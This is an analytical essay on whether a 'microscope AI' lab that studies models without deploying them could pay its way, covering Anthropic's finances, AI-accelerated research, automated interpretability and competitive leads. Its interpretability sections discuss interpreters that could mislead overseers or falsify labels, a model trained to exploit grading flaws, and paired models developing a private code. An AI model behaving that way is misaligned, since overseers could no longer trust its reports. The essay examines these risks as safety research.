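Anthropic gives the clearest recent picture of a laboratory's finances, because it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had 5,300 employees at the end of September. It had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year, although its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

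The revenue and computing figures below for the first half of the year come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The third-quarter figures come from Williams's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) and Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure |
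|---|---|---|
| January to June | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion |
| July to September | $16.8 billion | Nearly $10 billion |

Third-quarter revenue came to about $3.2 million per employee. A laboratory that only studied its models would earn none of this, but it would also avoid part of the computing bill, much of which pays for serving customers.

Training a single model can cost far less than these totals suggest. In 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Willison quotes, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). Some of those models had advanced the frontier.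 *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training. One commenter there points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, achieves 40% of that in practice and costs $2 an hour to rent. Then 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, which is less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter.

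A newcomer with $140 million couldn't train the same model, however, because it wouldn't know how. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Laboratories find better algorithms by running experiments, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that they use a lot of computing to compare training recipes before starting an expensive run. Developing a model therefore costs much more than the final run. *Private Company Research Note*, an anonymous compilation, puts Anthropic's training spending in 2025 at $4.1 billion, a rough figure because it relies on press reports of leaked documents.

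### The break-even condition

Let *h* again be the number of insights a laboratory gains in a year and *v* their average value to the world, counting those that come to nothing. Let *k* be the share of that value the laboratory can keep, *T* the yearly cost of training and experiments, and *I* the yearly cost of interpretation. The laboratory can pay its way if

*h* × *v* × *k* ≥ *T* + *I*

Of three imaginary laboratories, the first tries to stay at the frontier and spends $4 billion a year on training, close to the leaked figure for Anthropic. The second follows some way behind, and each year spends $140 million on one training run and $360 million on experiments. The third studies models that others have trained. They employ 500, 200 and 100 people on interpretation, respectively, and spend $1 million per person on pay, computing and laboratory tests.

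The table shows how many insights each laboratory would need every year if an average insight were worth $500 million. This is a generous assumption, since the protein ratio in the earlier example was worth $2 million.

| Laboratory | Yearly cost | Keeps 2% of the value | Keeps 10% | Keeps all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | $4.5 billion | 450 | 90 | 9 |
| Follower | $700 million | 70 | 14 | 1.4 |
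| Studies others' models | $100 million | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |

The published cases came to about five insights a year worldwide, and most were about chess. A frontier laboratory that kept 10% of the value would need 18 times as many, and each would have to be worth far more than a chess concept. If an average insight were worth only $2 million, even the laboratory with no training bill would need 500 a year.

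Anthropic, which deploys its models, took in about $183 million a day in the third quarter. A study-only laboratory that kept $50 million from each insight would need between three and four insights a day to match that revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the quarter, or roughly $1.8 billion, and 37 insights would bring in the same amount. But Anthropic had that money left over after paying for its training and research, whereas the study-only laboratory would first have to cover those costs.

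The condition is most sensitive to *v*, which nobody knows. One insight that led to a cure for Alzheimer's disease could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars and support a frontier laboratory for decades. A laboratory might reasonably bet on such a discovery, but it would need enough money to survive until the discovery came.

### Why a discoverer keeps so little

Companies that sell a model's answers can charge for each one, because the weights stay on their own computers and customers have to come back. R&D World cites an estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from 38% to more than 70%, which would leave more than 70 cents of each dollar of sales for training and other expenses.

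An insight is harder to charge for. Once a laboratory has told doctors that a protein ratio matters, they can use the ratio without paying again, and so can doctors who never paid. The laboratory also can't easily prove an insight's value without revealing it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations. The table includes a 2% column for this reason, though the estimate is an average across many kinds of technology.

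Patents help with some discoveries, but they usually last 20 years from filing and cover inventions, not facts about nature. In *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), the US Supreme Court rejected patents on a method of judging a drug's dose from the level of certain chemicals in a patient's blood. The Court held that the relation between the level and the right dose was a law of nature, and that telling doctors to measure the level and consider it added too little to make the method patentable. A laboratory that found the protein ratio would probably face the same objection. It could patent a new drug that acted on one of the proteins, or a new device for measuring them, but competitors could use the same insight to look for other drugs and devices.

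Getting from a promising biological target to an approved medicine also commonly takes ten years or more, and about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. Even if every insight paid $50 million after ten years, that would be worth only about $19 million today at an interest rate of 10%. The frontier laboratory in the table would then need 233 insights a year instead of 90.

The laboratory could keep its discoveries secret and use them itself. An investment firm that learned from a model how a market behaves might keep nearly all the profit, at least until other traders noticed the pattern or an employee joined a competitor. Secrecy is probably the easiest way to make *k* large, but it does little for anyone else, and microscope AI was meant to give people knowledge.

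### Organisations that come close

Some organisations partly resemble a study-only laboratory, but each has a source of money that a strict version would lack.

Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the Evo 2 and Alzheimer's studies, comes closest to the business the proposal requires. It looks inside scientific models for findings that its partners can use. But Arc Institute trained Evo 2 and Prima Mente trained Pleiades, so Goodfire didn't have to pay to train either model. Both partners also use their models' outputs. Prima Mente had already built an Alzheimer's classifier when the researchers looked inside it, so deployment helped create the demand for interpretation. Goodfire also has investors, and their funding doesn't show that scientific findings alone would cover its costs.

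Safe Superintelligence has no products yet. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that their first product would be a safe superintelligence and that the company would do nothing else until then. By the spring of 2025, investors had reportedly put in about $3 billion. So a laboratory can raise large sums without selling anything, but these investors expect an extremely valuable product eventually. A laboratory that only studied its models would have to tell such investors that it would never release the superintelligence.

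Anthropic's own history is similar. It made an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). Investors accepted such losses because they expected revenue to grow, and Mowshowitz says the company has raised $141 billion in total. Its legal form wouldn't have prevented it from choosing study. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people and a stated public purpose. A company could therefore make studying its models that purpose, if it could find stockholders willing to accept this.

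Governments and philanthropists don't need to make a profit, so they can count an insight's full value to everyone, as in the last column of the table. On that measure, the frontier laboratory needs nine insights a year, and the follower needs three every two years. Large scientific instruments are already funded this way. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, costs its member states more than a billion Swiss francs a year, and nobody expects it to earn that back by selling its findings. The James Webb Space Telescope cost about $10 billion.

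This fits Olah's comparison of interpretability with a telescope, and it is the most plausible way to pay for a study-only laboratory. But the telescope's cost was spread over more than two decades, and Anthropic now spends about that much on computing every three months. A model can also fall behind the frontier within months, while a telescope remains useful for years. According to Josh You, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. If the cost of staying at the frontier grew fourfold a year, a public programme that started at $4 billion would cost $64 billion two years later. Kaplan's figures suggest that single training runs needn't grow that fast, but a public laboratory would still have to discover the efficient methods that companies keep secret.

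It would also own something much easier to sell than a telescope. A government short of money could earn billions by selling access to the model, and the only new thing it would have to build is the computing capacity to serve customers. At every budget negotiation, it would have to decide again to study the model rather than sell access to it.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

A laboratory that refuses to deploy its models gives up both revenue and the use of those models in its own work, since even having a model write training code would count as deployment.

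OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how much the company's researchers now rely on coding agents. The figures below are from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| How long the task would take a person | Completed by agents, March | Completed by agents, October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

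The percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and may have risen partly because researchers learned which tasks to hand over. Success also varies with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed 75% of tasks writing complex code for running models.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August. OpenAI also asked 101 people how many colleagues they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40% of the team. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. But the question was hypothetical, and people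 may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

Anthropic's staff gave even higher estimates. In a March 2026 poll described in *When AI builds itself*, 130 research staff gave a median estimate that an early version of the model Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. In a more objective test, the company regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Agents do best at this kind of work, where the goal and the scoring method are fixed.

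Faster workers speed up the laboratory as a whole by less than their own gain in speed, as Amdahl's law predicts. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers who work 1.6 times as fast speed up AI progress by only 15% to 20%. Engineering is only part of the labour, experiments also need computing power, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data.

The evaluation organisation METR found a larger effect when it examined Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving 1.9 times as fast as in the past (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But this wasn't a controlled experiment, and outsiders can't check the reasoning because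 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Progress on tasks with clear goals may also be faster than progress in general. So AI probably speeds up its developers' progress by more than a few per cent, but the evidence that it has nearly doubled the pace comes from a single company.

### How the loss builds up

The uncertainty matters because even a modest difference in speed adds up. Suppose a study-only laboratory and a rival start with equally good models, and the first makes one year's worth of progress every year.

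| Rival's speed | Rival's progress after five years | Study-only laboratory's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast throughout | 6.0 years' worth | 1.0 |
| 1.9 times as fast throughout | 9.5 years' worth | 4.5 |
| 1.2 times as fast at first, with the ratio growing 20% a year | 8.9 years' worth | 3.9 |

In the last row, better models make better assistants, which then build better models, as the leading companies hope. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. The warning may overstate the danger, since a company selling shares has to list everything that could go wrong. But investors in a study-only laboratory would read the same warning knowing that their laboratory had ruled out the plan altogether.

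The older model would still be worth studying despite the lag, because people have hardly begun to extract what is inside existing models. A five-year-old genome model might still contain regularities that no biologist knows. But the rival could make the same discoveries first by querying a better model, and then patent or publish them. The study-only laboratory's insights would then be worth less, even if it found just as many.

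The laboratory could avoid much of this lag by renting its rivals' agents. At OpenAI's median of $2,400 per researcher per day, agents for 200 researchers would cost about $120 million over 250 working days. The laboratory would keep its promise never to deploy its own models, but it would be paying other companies to deploy theirs. Those companies could also raise their prices or keep their best agents for themselves.

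### Studying models that others have trained

The third laboratory in the break-even table saves the most money by not training a model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and record its activations, and a team with $100 million a year could study several at once. If its insights were worth $500 million each on average and it kept 10% of that value, it would need only two a year to break even.

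But somebody else has to train the model and give it away. Many companies that release open weights also sell services based on them, and could stop releasing the weights if doing so no longer suited their business. The best open models also trail the frontier, by six to seven months in cybersecurity according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. And since anyone can study the same weights, a competitor might find the same insight first, which reduces the share of its value the laboratory can expect to keep.

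Narrow scientific models may suit the purpose better. They are usually much smaller than frontier language models, so a university or a nonprofit can afford to train one, and they are trained on data about something people want to understand. The published record also supports this choice. AlphaZero, KataGo, Evo 2, Pleiades and the models behind Glyph all specialise in a game or a branch of biology or medicine, and none of the insights counted earlier came from inside a frontier language model. Researchers have worked hard to look inside language models, but mostly to find out how the models work, so the lack of such insights doesn't show that people can't learn about the world from them.

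A laboratory that studied narrow models could probably survive on grants and contracts, with an occasional valuable discovery. If it trained the models itself and never used their predictions, it could even keep a strict study-only commitment. But the laboratory would do little to solve the problem Hubinger raised, because it wouldn't offer a substitute for frontier AI. A better understanding of blood proteins doesn't give a company an alternative to agents that write its software, and the companies that build those agents would have no reason to stop.

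## Using AI to do the interpreting

A laboratory that can't find enough skilled researchers might use AI systems to study its models instead. In the review that raised the example of Go, Filan also doubted that people could inspect larger networks by hand. Olah's team had explained parts of an image-recognition network by then, but only by going through its neurons and weights one at a time.

The trouble is that a system able to explain what a very capable model has learned may itself be very capable, and people who read its explanations are relying on its outputs. A party that refused to deploy one powerful model might end up deploying another. This dilemma rests on three claims:

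- An interpreter has to be about as capable as the model it studies.
- Using an interpreter counts as deployment.
- People can't check an interpreter's explanations without trusting it.

### How a model labels a feature

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Sparse autoencoders already automate the first step. Automated interpretability uses a language model for the other two.

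The usual method goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, who used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. The idea came from Nick Cammarata, who also named microscope AI. It works like this:

1. Collect passages of text in which a neuron is very active.
2. Show GPT-4 the passages and the neuron's activation at each word, and ask for a short description.
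3. Give GPT-4 only the description and some text, and ask it to predict the activation at each word.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes one description: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". Suppose the neuron's real activations on the five words "We watched the film twice" are 0, 2, 0, 8 and 0, and GPT-4 uses the description to predict 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0. The score is the correlation between the real activations *a* and the predictions *p*, where a bar means an average:

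*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²)

Here *r* is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. If GPT-4 had predicted that the neuron would respond to "twice" instead of "film", the score would have been −0.32.

GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, but only a little over 1,000 of the descriptions scored 0.8 or more. According to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, most of the neurons with these high-scoring descriptions weren't very interesting, and people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions or when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its first attempt, but fell when the network under study was larger.

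### Interpreters that run experiments

Newer systems do more of a researcher's job. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents an agent that keeps several competing descriptions of a feature. For each description, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar prompts that shouldn't, runs them through the model, and revises the description based on the failures. One feature's original label was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature mainly responded to informal French.

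They scored the original and revised labels on seven measures and counted how often a revised one came first:

| Model running the agent | Features tested | A revised label came first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83% |

These figures are less impressive than they look. A feature could have four revised labels and one original, and if all five were equally good, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The agent also used the same seven measures to decide what to revise. The French example is better evidence that experiments help, since anyone can check it by reading the text that activates the feature.

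A different approach is to train a language model to read activations directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fed one model's activations into a specially trained copy of it and asked the copy questions in plain English. One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The copy named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. Training took little compute, at 10 hours on a single high-end chip for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours on a somewhat better chip for one with 70 billion.

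Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for questions. They made two copies of a model, then trained one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from those words alone. The first copy received a higher reward when the rebuilt activation was closer to the original. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy, their systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

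This helped Anthropic investigate an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred, from very slight clues, that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

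In another test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in how it was graded. With these descriptions, the agent could find the root cause of the model's behavior without seeing any training data. Features from a sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help it.

### How Glyph labels its features

Those systems explain how language models behave. Glyph, the Stanford project that found signs of future disease in medical records, applies automated labelling to knowledge about the world, so it is closer to microscope AI.

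For each of the 397 features that predicted a disease, Holland and colleagues took the patients in whom the feature was active and kept the quarter with the highest activations. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the records of 20 of these patients, chosen at random, and of 20 patients in whom the feature was inactive or nearly so. Gemini then wrote one sentence about what set the first group apart. Without the comparison group, Gemini might describe something that most patients in the hospital have in common.

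To test the sentence, they mixed the records of 20 new patients who had the feature with those of 20 who didn't. They gave a language model the sentence, told it that exactly half the patients had the feature, and had it sort them. The sentence passed if the model sorted at least 30 of the 40 patients (75%) correctly. Picking 20 patients at random would do that well only about once in 500 attempts, so a pass is good evidence that the sentence captures something true about the feature.

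Labels passed the test for 88.6% of the features from radiologists' reports but only 52.5% of those from CT scans. This is probably because Gemini labelled the scan features by reading the accompanying reports, so it could only name things that radiologists had written down. The label for one feature that predicted sepsis failed. Radiologists looked at the scans anyway, because the feature was closely related to many abnormal laboratory results, and saw that it was a pattern of swollen bowel loops. Anyone who discarded every label that scored below 75% would have missed one of the project's most interesting findings.

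A label can also pass while being too vague. If a feature responds to advanced cirrhosis, the label "patients with liver disease" might be enough to tell patients who have the feature from a random sample, even though it leaves out the advanced cirrhosis. Holland and colleagues suggest comparing patients who have the feature with similar patients who don't, which would be a harder test.

Even so, using AI saves a lot of labour. Labelling and testing 397 features requires 80 records per feature, or 31,760 in total. At two minutes a record, reading them alone would take a person about 1,060 hours, or half a working year.

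### Does the interpreter have to be as capable as the model?

In Glyph, the network that encodes the scans has learned patterns that Gemini, the interpreter, hasn't, but it can't produce text. The autoencoder has already isolated the pattern, so Gemini only has to identify what 20 patients have in common, which doesn't require the ability to predict sepsis. A general-purpose model that is a year or two old may therefore be good enough to interpret a narrow scientific model.

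Testing a description seems to need less ability than writing one. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that an open model with 8 billion parameters could use descriptions of features in GPT-2 small to predict where those features would be active, although not very accurately. But GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, so the tester was still more than 60 times as large as the model under study.

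The other cases follow the same pattern:

| Study | Interpreter | Model it studied |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-2 |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemma 2 |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Trained copy of the model | Models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, descriptions | Two trained copies of the model | Claude models up to Opus 4.6 |
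| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, investigation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Holland and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Narrow medical models |

None of them used an interpreter that was clearly less capable with language than the model it studied. Researchers naturally use the best model they can get, so this doesn't prove that a weaker interpreter would fail, but nobody has shown that one would succeed. To interpret the most capable model in the world, researchers would have to use a copy of it or something weaker.

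A weak interpreter is most likely to fail on the findings people want most. OpenAI noted in 2023 that a neuron might represent a single concept that people have no word for. Because a language model learns its words from people, it may be able to label a feature for cirrhosis but not usefully describe a liver pattern that no doctor has identified. The claim that interpreters must be highly capable is probably false for knowledge people already have, but it becomes more plausible as the knowledge becomes less familiar.

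### Does using an interpreter count as deployment?

Taken literally, a study-only commitment rules out all automated labelling, because people read the sentence Gemini writes and use it to get work done. This use is on the second rung of the ladder of uses, reading outputs.

It makes more sense to ask which dangers the commitment was supposed to prevent. In the comments on evhub's post, Steven Byrnes suggested that microscope AI is safe because the system doesn't model the consequences of its outputs, so it can't choose them to manipulate anyone. By that standard, a labeller that reads 40 records and returns a sentence is fairly close to an instrument. It can't change the network, it doesn't see what people do with its answer, and it doesn't need to plan. But an agent that designs experiments has to model the consequences of its actions. The one Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built also writes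 and runs code, and can alter a model's features to see what happens.

Read-only access offers limited protection, because an AI interpreter could still deliberately mislead decision-makers about a drug through what it writes. The risk depends on which model does the interpreting. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already in public use before Holland and colleagues gave it any patients' records, so using it to label features adds very little danger.

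The interpreters that Karvonen and colleagues and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built start out as copies of the model under study. If a laboratory considered its newest model too dangerous to answer questions, using this method would mean relying on descriptions written by a trained copy of that same model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that such a copy may report honestly even if the original would not, because its reward depends on describing the activation fully. That is a reasonable hope, but they haven't tested it on a model that was trying to deceive its interpreter.

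A party could therefore keep most of the safety it wanted by promising never to deploy its newest models and using older ones to interpret them. This would not strictly be a study-only strategy, because the party would be deploying AI one or two generations behind its rivals', though only to interpret newer models.

### Can people check the explanations?

An explanation that makes predictions can be tested whether a person or an AI wrote it. A doctor who distrusts Gemini can use the sentence to sort the 40 patients by hand. But most scores come from automatic tests, which can be easier to pass than they look.

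Chen examined a common test in which a model reads a description of a feature, sees a passage with some words marked, and decides whether the marked words fit the description. In stored results for 500 features of GPT-2, the genuine examples were nearly always passages of 17 tokens (words or parts of words) with the strongest activation on the middle token. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked got 97.9% right, averaged over genuine and false examples. The language models that read the descriptions got 83.8%. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, but a rule that only counted the marks depended less on this reconstruction and still got 96.9%.

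The original GPT-4 scores have a similar weakness. OpenAI's files list each neuron's most active passages first. On 400 neurons, a rule that predicted activity throughout the first five passages had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, while GPT-4's predictions from its descriptions averaged 0.160. Chen thought of the rule after looking at the data, which somewhat inflates its score.

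None of this shows that the models relied on the clues. In the few cases where the position of the marks pointed to the wrong answer, they rarely chose it. But a high score alone doesn't show that they used the descriptions. Chen's remedy is to remove the clues and then compare scores before and after shuffling the descriptions among the features. On ordinary passages cut at random points, one commercial scoring model reached 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it must have been using their content.

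Predicting when a feature is active still doesn't show what the network uses it for. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates. Changing the neurons had little or none of the effect the descriptions implied. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did better on a small example. They found signs that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit", edited the description to say "mouse", turned it back into an activation and inserted that. At a high enough strength, the insertion changed the rhyme about half the time.

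Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, proposed a stricter standard in the comments on evhub's post. By his standard, an interpretable version of a network is faithful if people can use it in place of the original without losing accuracy. The test compares only what the two versions do, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the interpretable one. Current descriptions fall far short of this standard. Even the best of those from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues leave out about a fifth of the variation in the activations, and they often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. These errors didn't become rarer with training. General themes were more reliable than details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it came up at several neighbouring words.

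Two other problems affect interpreters that write freely. The copy that describes and the copy that rebuilds might develop a private code, which would produce good scores without helping people understand anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French, and the scores dropped only slightly. The interpreter might also add knowledge of its own. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how a system can infer the likely surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. In medicine, an interpreter might detect that a feature relates to the liver and fill in the rest from textbook knowledge. Doctors would then mistake the interpreter's additions for something the scan model had discovered.

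People can also recheck a random sample of the labels. If 5% of a large set are wrong, checking 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong label. This works well against carelessness, but if an interpreter had falsified only one of Glyph's 397 labels, checking 59 would give only a 15% chance of finding it.

People can check individual explanations without trusting the AI interpreter, but each check takes time. Checking every explanation this way would give up most of the speed that automation was supposed to provide.

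### Hubinger's AI-assisted overseer

Olah expected interpretability to get harder again once models passed roughly human level. Simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat more capable models use confused concepts that don't quite match anything, and models near human ability use clearer concepts that people recognise. He thought that past human level, the concepts would stay clear but become increasingly alien.

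Hubinger suggested in the 2019 post that the final decline in interpretability might only reflect the limits of a human overseer. With an "amplified" overseer, roughly a person who can call on AI assistants, interpretability might keep improving or at least level off. The assistants could be earlier models that people had already checked, so that each generation helped people understand the next.

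The suggestion suits Hubinger's purpose of supervising a model during training. An overseer checking whether a model is safe needs a correct verdict, and it may not matter much if the assistants understand parts of the reasoning that the overseer doesn't. Microscope AI needs more than a verdict, because the doctor has to learn about the protein ratio. If a team of one person and a thousand AI assistants understands an alien concept but the person alone doesn't, the knowledge hasn't reached people.

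The chain of generations also depends on deployment from the start, because each model has to be used as an assistant before anyone can study its successor. Mistakes can carry over from one generation to the next. If each check had a 2% chance of passing a model that would mislead its overseers, the chance of at least one such model getting through in five generations would be almost 10%.

### Proving properties of the whole network

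In formal checking, people write down a property that a network should have, and a program tries to prove that the property holds for every possible input, without any explanation of what the network has learned.

Suppose part of a blood-test network computes the larger of 0 and 3*r* − *b*, where *r* is a protein ratio between 1 and 2 and *b* is another measurement between 0 and 1. Then 3*r* is between 3 and 6, so the result is between 2 and 6 for every possible patient. A checking program computes ranges like these for the whole network, layer by layer. It accounts for every weight, including those that nobody can interpret, and people need to trust only the checker, much as mathematicians trust the proof checker Lean.

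In a large network, however, simple ranges soon become too wide to be useful, and exact checking is NP-hard even for common types of small network. Somebody also has to be able to state the property. "The risk score never falls when the ratio rises" is easy to write down, but nobody knows how to write "the model isn't trying to deceive us" as a formula over its weights. A proof also covers only the network's behavior, so it can't establish that the risk scores are accurate for patients.

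A guarantee of this kind mainly gives people a reason to rely on a model's outputs, which helps a party that deploys. It teaches a study-only party very little. There is one use that would help both. If an AI interpreter claimed that a short rule *g* captured what a network *f* does, a checker could try to prove that

|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ *ε*

for every input *x* in some range, where *ε* is the largest error that people will accept. They could then learn the rule without trusting the system that found it. This would meet Goh's standard with certainty, at least for networks small enough to check and simple enough to have such a rule.

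### What people still have to do

Automation makes finding, interpreting and testing faster, but people still have to learn the results. If each of GPT-4's 307,200 descriptions of GPT-2's neurons were ten words long, reading them at 238 words a minute would take more than five working weeks, and GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards. Nobody would read them all, so a person or a program has to choose which ones people see.

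AI can also choose which features people see. The agent that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built also searches for features on a topic that the user names. It starts with many candidates, and a language model then discards all but 0.2% to 4% of them. Users see only the remaining features and can't easily tell whether the best one was discarded.

Glyph shows how the next step might happen. Its users can ask an AI agent questions in ordinary English. When one asked for the best predictors of heart attacks, the agent listed ten and added that a raised white blood cell count was the most interesting independent signal. A senior researcher would normally make that judgement about what deserves attention. In another published demonstration, the agent looked for the patient most similar to a given one and named iron-deficiency anaemia among the rarest features they shared, but its own table doesn't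 list the condition. The agent's summary also put two other shared features below 0.21%, while the table gave 0.26% and 0.43%. The researchers may have introduced these mismatches when preparing the example for publication, but someone who read only the summary wouldn't have noticed them.

A laboratory can move from studying an AI to deploying one gradually. It might let AI write the labels, then pick the promising ones, design the follow-up tests and draft the conclusions, with a person approving them at the end. To check whether it has made that move, the laboratory can switch the interpreter off and ask its staff why the latest finding is true. The interpreter was a research aid if they can explain and defend the finding, because they have then learned something from the model. If they can only repeat the summary, the laboratory has deployed an AI researcher and is running much of the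 risk it meant to avoid, while its rivals also use the same kind of system for everything else.

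## Holding back through a lead or an agreement

A party that studies its models without deploying them can keep doing so if it is far enough ahead of rivals who deploy theirs, or if it can persuade those rivals to hold back too. It can rely on a lead without anyone else's consent, but only until rivals catch up. An agreement could last longer, provided each side believes the other is keeping it.

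### How long a lead would last

Olah's remaining hope for microscopes depended partly on the leading coalition being far ahead. According to evhub, the coalition would also need really good interpretability tools. It might then hold out long enough to learn how to align agents, or make them reliably do what people want, or it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a position so strong that no rival could challenge it.

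The lead over open-weight models is the easiest to measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

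Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the test questions are public and eight to ten where they are private, perhaps because developers can train on public questions.

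However, the leading coalition's nearest rival may be another developer of closed models, and much closer behind. Unreleased models also make any lead harder to judge, since, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. If a laboratory keeps each new model to itself for four months, its lead over the open models is about seven months instead of three. But its rivals may be holding models back too, so it can't be sure how far ahead of them it is.

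Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a model in which catching up takes longer. Each month the follower makes some progress through its own research and some by copying the leader:

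follower's progress = own research + *δ* × gap

Gan sets *δ* so that copying closes about 11% of the gap each month. At first, copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as the gap shrinks, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. These numbers describe a scenario and aren't measurements of any country.

A study-only party wouldn't stop training, but it would advance more slowly than a rival whose models help with the research. If its lead is worth *L* months of its own progress and the rival moves *r* times as fast, the rival catches up after *L*/(*r* − 1) months. With the two speeds used earlier for laboratories, that gives:

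| Lead | Rival 1.2 times as fast | Rival 1.9 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 months | 3.3 months |
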